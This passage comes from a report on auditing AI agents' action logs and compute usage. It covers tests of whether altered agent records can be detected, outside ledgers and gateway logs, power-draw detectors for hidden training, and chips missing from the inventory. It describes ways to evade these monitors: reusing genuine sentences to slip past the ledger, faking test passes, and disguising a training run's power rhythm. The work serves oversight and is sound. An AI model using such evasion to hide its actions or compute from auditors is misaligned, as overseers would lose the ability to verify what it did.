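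3. The auditor has exactly the same records for both months, so any rule for reading them must give the same verdict on both.
4. If the verdict is that the claim is true, it is wrong about the second month. If the verdict is that the claim is false, it is wrong about the first. A sound rule must therefore leave the claim undecided.

Signatures do not help reveal the omitted action, because it has no entry to sign. Even an outsider's copy of the batch codes would be the same in both months.

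The proof depends on the assumption in its second step that the two months look alike. If every email has to pass through a mail gateway that another party runs, an email the harness omits still changes the gateway's log, so the two months no longer look alike. An auditor can therefore test any proposed evidence by asking whether it would change if the agent did something the harness didn't record.

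A rule that never errs is also a high standard. An auditor who accepts some risk of error could certify a log because its harness rarely omits anything, but the auditor would need a source other than the log to establish that rate. The proof also makes an assumption that favors the company, which is that the monitored party may omit actions but never invents them.

### How well readers spot a false record

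Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested both omission and invention. They first examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software. The other three keep an append-only log, but the software being checked writes that too.

Language models made these judgements by reading the source code. A second model, from a different company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. People checked a sample of the models' verdicts on other properties, and agreement fell just short of the target. They didn't check the verdicts on this property, so the finding is plausible but would be stronger if they had.

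Dai and colleagues then ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, using models from three companies. They copied 115 of the records and removed, reworded or invented one message in each copy. To keep the changes subtle, they used only methods whose altered copies a strong model could not tell from the originals when shown both side by side. Readers then saw one record at a time and had to decide whether somebody had altered it.

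| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean records. Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, but if one record in a hundred were altered, about nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

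From the same kinds of record, the three models reading them correctly named the fault in the code in 74 to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words.

Omissions matter most for gap analysis, and Dai and colleagues tested them separately. They removed one of the model's replies from each of 14 records, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro whether the records were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 unfaithful and DeepSeek called 8. But Claude also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and DeepSeek 11 of 14, so their answers were useless for detecting the omission. Both models were much better at spotting a made-up sentence that the harness had added, which Claude caught in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11 of 14.

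### What an outside ledger added

Dai and colleagues also kept a second log, the ledger, outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so the ledger recorded every request to the model and reply from it, every program started and every file changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the record, while anything found only in the record was an invention or a rewrite.

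Zhao and colleagues cite this work's finding that a hash chain detected none of 28 false records and an outside log detected all 28. In this narrow test, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The harness wrote each falsehood before computing the hash, so the chain was bound to pass. The test shows that a hash chain can't detect records that were false when written, but it doesn't measure how often an outside log would succeed in practice. It was also the easiest of the ledger's tests, because the researchers knew in advance what was false.

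Two harder tests are more informative. In the first, the program checked 115 altered records, one at a time, from runs that were new to it, and caught 109. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain. It flagged 37 of the 115 clean records under the exceptions Dai and colleagues had planned. It flagged only one after they added more exceptions, but they wrote some of those after seeing these records.

For the second test, they set all the rules in advance and used runs with a third company's model. This time the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records.

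The search for omissions reported something in 15 of those clean records, and the reports were correct. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Nobody had tampered with the records, and each looked complete. This is good evidence that checking against a second record can reveal faults nobody was looking for.

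Giving readers the ledger as well as the record barely changed how often they named the fault in the code. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the ledger helped readers find alterations, so the gains come from the mechanical comparison.

They also looked for ways to defeat the ledger. A model given the rules tried to insert fabrications that the program would not detect. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded until a small change to the rules blocked them. In another test, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the false pass entered the model's side of the ledger too. The environment side had recorded the test program's failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

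Dai and colleagues confined each run to a sandbox and limited it to seven minutes. An agent that works for days on a company's live systems has many more ways to act, so the detection rates may be lower there.

### Matching two logs in both directions

Auditors have long compared records in this way. To check for missing entries, they take an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the company's books. To check for invented entries, they work in reverse, from the books to outside evidence. Zhao and colleagues recommend the same for agents. The second record can be the log of a gateway that every relevant action must pass through, or a record of effects, such as emails delivered or changes to a database.

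Suppose the traces of Larkmoor's agents list 9,400 external requests on one day, and the gateway's log lists 9,412. The totals differ by 12, but when the auditor matches individual entries, 9,396 appear in both records, 16 only in the gateway's log and 4 only in the traces, so 20 need an explanation.

Some of the 16 may be automatic retries, where the harness logged one request and the network software sent it twice. Others may be actions the harness missed. The 4 may have failed before reaching the gateway, taken another route, or been fabricated. Comparing totals would have hidden most of this, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

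Matching is easier here than at sea, because the company can design its systems for it. If the harness gives each action an identifier and the gateway logs the same one, the auditor doesn't need probability scores like Paolo and colleagues'. Without identifiers, the auditor has to match by time, destination and content, and can easily confuse two similar requests made a second apart.

For the blank trace on day 11, the auditor would check the gateway's log for 02:00 to 08:00. Requests from that agent's account would be strong evidence that the trace is incomplete. If there were none, the agent could still have edited files inside Larkmoor's own systems, so the auditor would also check a record of effects, such as the code repository. Neither record is likely to show the agent reading a local file, since that changes nothing and sends nothing outside.

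### Where a second record fails

A gateway's log is complete only if agents cannot act without going through the gateway. For the runs with the third company's model, Dai and colleagues enforced this by giving each run a network whose only exit was their logging point, and no other connection succeeded. An auditor can check this at a company by trying to reach an outside server from an agent's machine without going through the gateway.

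Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then confirm that the operator had not altered or disabled the recording. They have not built this, and stolen keys or channels outside the protected hardware would still be risks.

**Shared accounts.** A gateway may record which account sent a request but not who was using it. In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, one email came from the agent's account but is missing from the agent's log, and a person may have sent it. If Larkmoor's 200 agents all used one account, the auditor could show that some agent's trace was incomplete but not which agent's. Giving each agent its own login that no person can use solves most of this problem.

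Comparing two logs is less useful if both lose the same entries. Suppose each log loses 1% of its entries. If the losses are independent, both logs miss about 10 of every 100,000 actions. If a shared collector drops the entries, both miss the same 1,000, and comparing them reveals no gap. Microsoft's logging fault in September 2024 affected several services at once, so a customer who compared logs from two of them might have found matching gaps. The harness and the gateway should therefore use separate collectors and storage, and preferably have different administrators.

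A complete second log of an agent's work creates a privacy risk because it duplicates every customer message the agent handled. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields needed for the check and limiting who can access them and for how long they are kept. To match an email, for example, the gateway can store a code computed from the attachment instead of the attachment.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design encrypts each entry with its own key, so an auditor who needs the content of three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. This protection depends on cooperation, because a court could order the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch.

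**Ownership of the second record.** Zhao and colleagues treat a gateway run by another team in the same company as independent. That is reasonable if the concern is a careless engineer, but not if it is the company's management, who could order both teams to alter their logs. Dai and colleagues address this by using a copy that the operator does not hold. The model provider had stored all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and its copies matched the ledger exactly.

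This works for a business that rents its model from a provider. A developer whose agents run on its own model is also the provider, so it holds both copies. If Larkmoor is in this position, its auditor would need evidence from outside the company, such as the logs of a code-hosting service or the cloud provider's record of network traffic from rented machines. Neither would show a job that stayed on Larkmoor's own chips. For that, the auditor would need physical evidence such as power readings.

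## Accounting for compute that the logs do not explain

Power readings are easier to interpret once an auditor knows how many chip-hours the logs leave unexplained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this calculation compute accounting. An outside party measures how much compute an operator used, then checks whether the declared uses add up to nearly all of it. The paper deals with agreements between rival states, but the arithmetic is the same for a single company.

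### The residual

The auditor begins with capacity, the number of chip-hours that the accelerators in the inventory could deliver. From this the auditor subtracts the chip-hours that declared jobs used and those that the operator recorded as idle or lost to faults. The remainder is the residual. Suppose Larkmoor's records for the month give these totals:

| | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
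| Capacity (10,000 accelerators for 30 days) | 7,200,000 | 100% |
| Declared jobs | 6,600,000 | 91.7% |
| Recorded as idle or faulty | 300,000 | 4.2% |
| Residual | 300,000 | 4.2% |

The six-hour gap on day 11 makes up 4,800 chip-hours, or 1.6% of the unexplained total, so explaining it would still leave nearly all of that total unaccounted for. The rest may be spread over thousands of intervals too short to stand out in the schedule.

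Some of the residual is probably restart time after hardware faults. If Larkmoor's training run fails as often as Meta's did and takes as long to recover, restarts that the scheduler doesn't record could account for up to 100,000 chip-hours a month, a third of the residual. Small bookkeeping errors also matter because the residual is a small difference between large numbers. A 1% error in the declared hours changes the residual by 66,000 chip-hours, or 22%. There appears to be no published figure for a normal residual, so the auditor would have to compare Larkmoor's residual with those from its earlier months.

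The cloud provider's bills show only how long Larkmoor rented the machines. The auditor needs the provider's usage data or a power reading to work out how much of that time the machines were in use.

### From chip-hours to operations

Rules on training usually count arithmetic operations. US Executive Order 14110, for example, temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ of them, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the conversion:

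operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Avellar and Grunewald want cloud providers to do this calculation for each large customer twice a year. A provider that can't measure utilisation could combine billed hours with a default utilisation value, or infer the number of operations from power use.

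Larkmoor's residual is 300,000 × 3,600 = 1.08 billion chip-seconds. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, that is

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.08 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations.

At this rate, Larkmoor would need about 19 years of residuals to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a developer with 100,000 accelerators that failed to explain the same 4.2% of its chip-hours over a year would have a residual of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than half of the threshold. To cut the residual to a tenth of the threshold, it would have to explain all but 0.8% of its chip-hours. A percentage tolerance is therefore of little use until the auditor converts it into operations.

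The auditor should report the residual as a range, because the conversion depends on both utilisation and peak speed. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Peak speed varies with the number format. An A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. If the unexplained work at Larkmoor ran at 50% utilisation, which is common in training, and in a format twice as fast, the residual would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 4 × 10²³.

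### Checking the declared jobs

So far the auditor has accepted the schedule's figure of 6.6 million chip-hours. But a job can hold 5,000 accelerators for a month without using their full capacity. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to check for this.

The first compares the time a job took with the time it should have needed. The auditor works out how many operations the declared model, data and code require, and can rerun random parts of the job on trusted chips to confirm that it took place as described. Then

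explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation).

Larkmoor's training run took up 3.6 million chip-hours. Suppose Larkmoor declares 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would require all of those chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the auditor believes that a competent team would have reached 42%, the declared operations account for only 3.43 million chip-hours, and the residual grows by 170,000. At 50%, it grows by 720,000, which is more than twice the original residual.

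An inefficient developer can therefore look like a dishonest one. Baker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest assuming a level of utilisation that operators can reach in practice, and helping honest operators to reach it. For a company audit, the developer's earlier runs on the same chips would be a natural basis for comparison.

The second method uses the chips' power consumption to estimate how many operations they performed, and compares this estimate with the declared number. The two differ even for honest training, because developers often recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. Baker and colleagues would limit how much recomputation an operator can claim.

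In the third method, the auditor counts a chip-hour as explained only if its physical trace, such as the pattern of power use over time, fits the declared job. This method needs no estimate of operations, but the auditor has to know what trace each kind of job produces.

The second and third methods need sensors that the operator doesn't control. Baker and colleagues expect that keeping errors small would require about one sensor per chip, and that one per server rack would be cheaper but less exact. They think the methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared compute. They didn't test the methods, but three studies from late 2026 provide the first evidence of how well parts of them work.

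### Whether the chips were working at all

The easiest thing to learn from a power meter is whether chips were busy. In the tests for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. A fully loaded A100 draws about 370 watts.

If Larkmoor's accelerators were similar, the 800 with no recorded job on day 11 would have drawn 50 to 77 kilowatts if idle and nearly 300 if busy. Meters on those racks would easily show which was the case. A single meter for the hall would be less conclusive, since the difference is about a tenth of what all 6,000 of Larkmoor's own accelerators draw at full load, and another job could have started or stopped at the same time.

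The auditor could do the same for the whole residual. If the racks drew idle power during most of the unexplained hours, the scheduler probably failed to record idle time. If they drew full power, somebody was using them, and the auditor needs to find out what for.

### Recognising training in a data centre's power use

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and draw a lot of power, then exchange results and draw less, repeating this cycle about once a second. Chips that answer customers' requests don't share such a cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this cycle in a facility that the operator claims only serves customers.

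Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power use of one. In half of the simulations, one large training run took up 90% of the peak power. In the other half, customer requests replaced that run. Both halves also included eight small training and fine-tuning jobs as background. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they used a method from sonar that can follow a signal as its frequency changes.

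The detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of five-minute windows without a large run. It detected every window with a large run when the drift was small, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An electricity meter that records a total every few minutes can show that a hall was busy, but not this rhythm.

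Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways an operator might try to evade the detector, at 46 settings. The detector still caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of them. The most effective of the 46 hid 55% of windows, and a further variant hid 73%.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so a detector that misses most windows can still catch it. But with 288 windows in a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms daily at an innocent facility. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one running score. For each window they calculated p, roughly the share of windows without a large run that look at least as suspicious, and multiplied the score by

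1 / (2√p).

A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, and an ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000. If the windows are independent and there is no hidden training, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 1 in 1,000. It sounded three times in 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

They applied this test to 200 simulated day-long runs for each of the two strongest kinds of evasion:

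| Share of runs flagged after | Evasion that hid 55% of windows | Evasion that hid 73% of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Longer observation would hardly improve the last figure. About 25 of the 200 runs that used the stronger evasion had scores that did not tend to grow, so the test would never flag them.

In small training experiments, however, the stronger evasion needed 93% more compute to produce an equally good model, and the other needed 267% more. An operator who hides a run from the meter therefore has more chip-hours to hide from the accounts. If the 93% figure held at Larkmoor's scale, its entire residual would be enough for only about half as much training as it seems to be. That is uncertain, because the experiments used a model with 30 million parameters, and an operator may find an untested method that needs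 less compute.

The false-alarm rates are also less certain than the detection rates. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but they built the model of customer requests themselves and could not check it against real requests. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, also produces a regular pattern, and so does the power-management circuit of an A100. A real facility might repeat the same innocent pattern for weeks, so its windows might not be independent.

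The main difficulty with Larkmoor is that it openly trains models, so a rhythm detected in a hall that holds the declared training run would not be evidence of undeclared training. The method would be useful where the 3,000 serving accelerators have their own meter, though the auditor would still have to allow for any small training jobs that Larkmoor had declared.

### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

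An auditor who wants to detect undeclared work of any kind, not just training, has to start from the declared work and look for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this by clamping a sensor around a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recording 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, served a small language model, trained it, or ran other programs.

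He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling), with no examples of training. The detector scores each five-second window by how much it differs from those recordings, and it raises an alarm when three of five successive windows differ too much.

In Kimpson's tests on data he had also used for development, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, the monitor caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared work, half of them within three seconds. The alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. The evasions were fixed in advance, and no operator adapted them to the detector.

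Two earlier detectors, which other researchers trained on labelled examples of training, did much worse on some kinds of evasion that those examples did not include. Kimpson reports detection rates of 43% for one and 48 to 88% for the other, though a second test raised the latter's rate back to at least 98%.

**False alarms.** The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. If each of Larkmoor's 3,000 serving accelerators had a monitor with the same rate, the auditor would receive about 340 false alarms an hour, or 8,200 a day.

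Even this estimate is weak, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The one alarm came during that idle time, and there was none in the 0.475 hours when the chip served the model. With so little data, the true rate while serving could be anywhere from close to zero to 6.3 an hour. The higher rate would mean 19,000 false alarms an hour across Larkmoor's serving chips.

To get no more than one false alarm a week from 3,000 monitors, the auditor needs a false-alarm rate below one in 504,000 chip-hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million chip-hours without a false alarm, or three weeks on all 3,000 chips. The auditor would have to be sure that no undeclared work took place during that time.

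A more practical approach is to ignore single alarms and look for many at once. If each chip spends 0.1% of its time in false alarm, the top of Kimpson's range for idle chips, about three of the 3,000 would be in alarm at any moment. A hidden job on 300 chips would set off about 300 alarms together. This approach works only if false alarms are independent, and a software update that changes how the chips serve requests could set off all 3,000 at once.

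The monitor depends on the auditor's reference recordings of permitted work. In one test, Kimpson left out the recordings of idle time, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That mistake is easy to notice. Recordings from a single day are also too narrow. A reference made from a few minutes of text generation on one day caused the monitor to flag 29% of the same work on other days.

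A contaminated reference is more dangerous because it produces no warning. If undeclared work runs while the auditor records the reference, the monitor can learn to treat that work as normal, much as Ford and colleagues' model learns to treat a fleet that isn't transmitting as normal. Kimpson advises auditors to witness the recording and then test the monitor by deliberately running training. The test should resemble work that somebody might hide, because a monitor with a contaminated reference can still recognise training that is run openly.

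An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. This helps with compute accounting, since the auditor wants to find every undeclared use. But an engineer who ran a hardware test without listing it could also set off an alarm. A company that serves many models to changing numbers of customers would need far more reference recordings than Kimpson's one small model did.

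### How much hidden computation a power reading leaves open

Neither detector measures how many operations took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that total energy use sets only a loose limit on that number.

The total energy a chip uses is

(energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead.

The meter records only the total, and the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. Overhead, the power a chip uses without doing any declared work, ranged from about 60 to 101 watts after allowing for measurement error.

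An auditor has to accept any reading that the declared work could honestly have produced. The hidden operations therefore can't exceed

(range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation.

They must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the smaller of the two limits applies. The worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's peak capacity. With 0.51 picojoules as the lowest cost of a hidden operation, the energy limit is

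0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16,

where 0.26 is the contribution of the overhead. The meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format.

This limit assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of programs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. In the most successful pair, the hidden work was 41% of the chip's capacity. The true limit for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116%.

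The table shows that the limit falls when the auditor knows more. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column multiplies the result for one A100 by Larkmoor's peak capacity of 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations a month. This column is only a rough guide because Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their formula to many chips.

| What the auditor knows | Hidden work the meter can't exclude, as a share of peak capacity | At Larkmoor, in 10²⁴ operations a month |
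|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% | 30 |
| What the declared work costs when the auditor reruns it | 34% | 8.8 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as part of a real language model | 7.1% | 1.8 |
| That the chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 5.9% | 1.5 |

Larkmoor's residual is about 0.4 in the units of the last column. Even when every condition is met, the uncertainty in the power reading is more than three times that residual.

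The conditions are also hard to meet. Rerunning the declared work helps only if the auditor knows what clock speed the original chips ran at, and no method for measuring this from outside is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, the limit stays near 100%. The third row is an assumption about what an operator would want to hide, which no measurement can confirm.

An auditor should therefore use the energy meter to find out which of the unexplained chip-hours were busy, not to estimate from total energy how many operations the logs missed. Multiplying these busy chip-hours by peak speed and a high utilisation gives an upper limit on the missing operations.

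### Chips outside the inventory

All of these methods start from a list of known chips, so they can miss chips that were never listed, just as transponder records miss a boat that never carried a transponder. Suppose Larkmoor also has 1,000 accelerators in a rented building that it never mentioned to the auditor. They could deliver 720,000 chip-hours a month, more than twice the residual. But the capacity in the table doesn't include them, so the residual stays at 4.2% even when they are in use. The auditor has no meter in that building either.

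Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared use of known chips and undeclared chips as separate problems. Nuclear inspectors have faced a problem like that of undeclared chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting declared facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald cite this as one reason it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency has since considered a broader range of information about each country.

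An account with a second cloud provider can hide compute just as a secret building can. Each provider's records are complete, but neither shows the customer's total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud. An auditor of one company could check its payments for cloud providers that its inventory doesn't list.

The inventory can also list chips that are no longer there. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors after the real machines had left. In a compute account, the dummies would appear as idle chips while the real ones ran elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald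 advise inspectors to read the labels and also check that the equipment works.

A random sample is enough to detect a large shortage of chips. If 500 of the 10,000 accelerators on Larkmoor's list were gone, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling from Larkmoor's own list cannot reveal chips that were never on it. To find those, the auditor has to start from the manufacturer's or seller's records and ask where each chip is now.

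Chips are hard to track from the factory. NVIDIA sells some directly and others through server makers and distributors, and the distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think tracking every sale would not be feasible. They suggest a central register of serial numbers, from which officials could pick chips at random. The owner would then have to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 accelerators, so they could probably cope with a few more removals.

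Some chips can also help show where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply shows that the chip can't be far from the server. NVIDIA is developing a version of this. The method works only for installed chips that are connected to a network, so it can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. A capable operator can also distort the timing. A register would still show which chips had never replied.

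### Finding chips and finding ships

Satellites can find a ship on open water that has stopped broadcasting its position, but they cannot count chips inside a building. Baker and colleagues say that satellite and infrared images could help identify a hidden data centre, but they treat these images as a supplement because they could miss a well-concealed site or many small ones.

Chips are nevertheless easier to account for than most other inputs to AI. Baker and colleagues point out that datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, and that electricity and skilled staff have many other uses. High-end accelerators are specialised, and in large numbers they need buildings, cooling and a lot of power. At 370 watts each, 100,000 accelerators would draw 37 megawatts before cooling. A load that size usually requires a substation and leaves records with utilities and builders. The 1,000 accelerators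 in Larkmoor's imaginary building would draw 0.37 megawatts, a load that could pass for that of an ordinary commercial building.

Small hidden sites also matter more than small boats. A boat too small for radar to detect can catch only a limited amount of fish, but the chips in many small sites can work on the same model if fast enough connections link them. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at training across separate clusters.

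Paolo and colleagues also used radar to estimate how many fishing vessels nobody publicly tracks. No sensor gives a comparable count of chips. The closest substitute is the number of chips sold across the whole market minus the number that somebody has located. Few companies make high-end accelerators, and each chip has a serial number, so this calculation is more feasible for chips than for fishing boats. The result would include broken, stored and resold chips as well as hidden ones. An auditor at Larkmoor could learn from it only that unlocated chips exist, unless the sales records named Larkmoor as the buyer.

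## Estimating how much activity the logs missed

After confirming that records are missing, an auditor has to work out how much activity they would have shown. For compute, this mostly means subtracting the logged amount from the total, because the number of chips fixes the total. Agent actions have no fixed total, so the auditor has to estimate the missing part from the surviving records.

### Hidden hours at sea

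A ship still exists while it isn't transmitting, so the length of a gap measures how much of its time went unrecorded. Welch and colleagues added up the 55,368 gaps they had classified as suspected switch-offs and got 206,707 days, or 6.0% of the time that fishing vessels spent at sea in the study area. With a two-week cap on gaps, the total fell to 100,800 days, or 3.2%, so about half of the higher estimate depends on gaps longer than two weeks.

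They assigned the hidden hours to places by linear interpolation, drawing a straight line from the point where a vessel disappeared to the point where it reappeared and spreading the hours along it. This works well enough for short gaps, even though fishing boats don't sail in straight lines. According to *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, nearly all activity in gaps shorter than a week falls within one degree of the line (about 111 km from north to south), and 84% of gaps are that short. For gaps of one to two weeks, 80% of the activity is that close, and the share keeps falling as gaps get longer. A vessel missing for a month may have crossed an ocean. It may also have spent three weeks in port, in which case most of the gap hides no activity at sea.

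The cap matters most for tuna purse seiners, whose hidden share is 10.7% with it and 20.6% without it. For squid boats the figures are 5.0% and 7.2%.

The range of 3.2 to 6.0% reflects only the treatment of long gaps and ignores the classifier's errors. If the rule catches 47% of deliberate gaps and 86% of its flags are correct, as in the test set, the higher figure should be

6.0% × 0.86 / 0.47 ≈ 11%,

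provided that all these groups of gaps last equally long on average. If only 5% of gaps at sea are deliberate, precision drops to 40% and the same correction gives 5.1%. The published range is therefore narrower than the real uncertainty about deliberate switch-offs, and it covers only vessels that use AIS.

An auditor who wants to estimate all the missing activity, whatever the cause, doesn't need the classifier. *Unseen overlap* counts every gap longer than 12 hours in the northeast Pacific and finds that gaps hid 6 to 19% of the activity of fishing vessels with AIS, again depending on how it treats gaps over two weeks.

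The maritime method works for chips but not for agents, because an agent may have done nothing during a gap in its log. If Larkmoor's coding agent averages 40 tool calls an hour when it is working, it could have made 240 calls or none during the six-hour gap on day 11.

### What ordinary telemetry loses

Telemetry is the stream of records that programs automatically send about their own activity. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source telemetry standard, documents when its collector drops data. If the destination stops responding, the collector holds unsent records in memory and retries for up to five minutes by default, then drops them. If the queue fills up sooner, the collector drops new records as they arrive. A ten-minute network fault can therefore remove a block of records even though nobody intended it and every program worked as designed.

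*Source-Bounded Exact Recovery over Docker's Logs API* (Amoaba, 2026) measured such losses with Docker, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers and keeps their output. Each test program wrote 5,000 records for a collector to copy. Grafana Alloy, a standard collector, made a complete copy in 20 of 60 runs. LogDeck, which Amoaba had repaired after earlier tests exposed a fault, did so in all 60.

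Alloy caught up without loss after a pause. But in all ten runs where a program finished its work and exited quickly, Alloy copied none of the program's 5,000 records. When Alloy itself restarted or crashed, it never copied what the program had written in the meantime. Docker still held all of these records, so an auditor could have recovered them by asking before somebody deleted the container. After that, neither collector could recover them.

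In one run, Alloy missed 1,353 records and copied 1,479 others twice, so its log had 126 more entries than it should have had.

Operators also deliberately discard records to save storage, keeping only a sample of traces. *Mint* (2024) reports that at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, 27.17% of analysts' trace searches over 30 days were for traces that sampling had discarded. This shows how often analysts needed discarded traces, but it doesn't measure the share of traces discarded.

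Even the traces that remain may be incomplete. Huye (2026) describes tracing data as routinely incomplete, with records dropped during overloads. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, tried to rebuild the path of each request through Alibaba's systems. When they discarded every inconsistent trace, 58.32% of the 2021 traces and 86.42% of the 2022 traces were accurately rebuilt. Their method, which fills gaps with information recorded elsewhere in the same trace, raised these shares to 83.82% and 98.6%.

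These figures suggest that log entries lost without any intent to hide them tend to go missing in blocks, which affects any estimate of how many are missing. None of the figures is a general loss rate that an auditor could apply to Larkmoor.

### Counting what two lists both missed

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of a later catch carries marks, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two incomplete lists of the same things, with items on the first list treated as marked. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) mentions studies that used it to count casualties of armed conflicts and victims of modern slavery.

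For an agent, one list could be its telemetry and the other the end state, meaning the files, database rows and sent messages that exist when the work is over. Suppose that matching the two gives these counts:

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| In telemetry | 150 | 100 |
| Not in telemetry | 20 | ? |

Telemetry holds 250 actions, and the end state shows 150 of them, or 60%. If the end state also shows 60% of the actions that telemetry missed, then the 20 it shows are 60% of about 33. The other 13 are in neither record. In one step,

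actions in neither record = 20 × 100 / 150 ≈ 13,

which brings the total to about 283.

*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) lists four assumptions behind this calculation. The population must be closed, which for an auditor means that both lists cover the same agents and the same hours. Matching between the lists must be perfect. In at least one list, every action must have the same chance of inclusion. The lists must also be independent, meaning that an action's presence in one does not change its chance of being in the other.

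The independence assumption causes the most trouble because a violation would show only in the missing cell of the table. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of a cancer registry that uses death certificates and hospital discharge records as its two lists. Both are more likely to include severe cases, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of missed cases is too low.

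The size of the error follows from the odds ratio between the lists,

(in both × in neither) / (only in telemetry × only in the end state).

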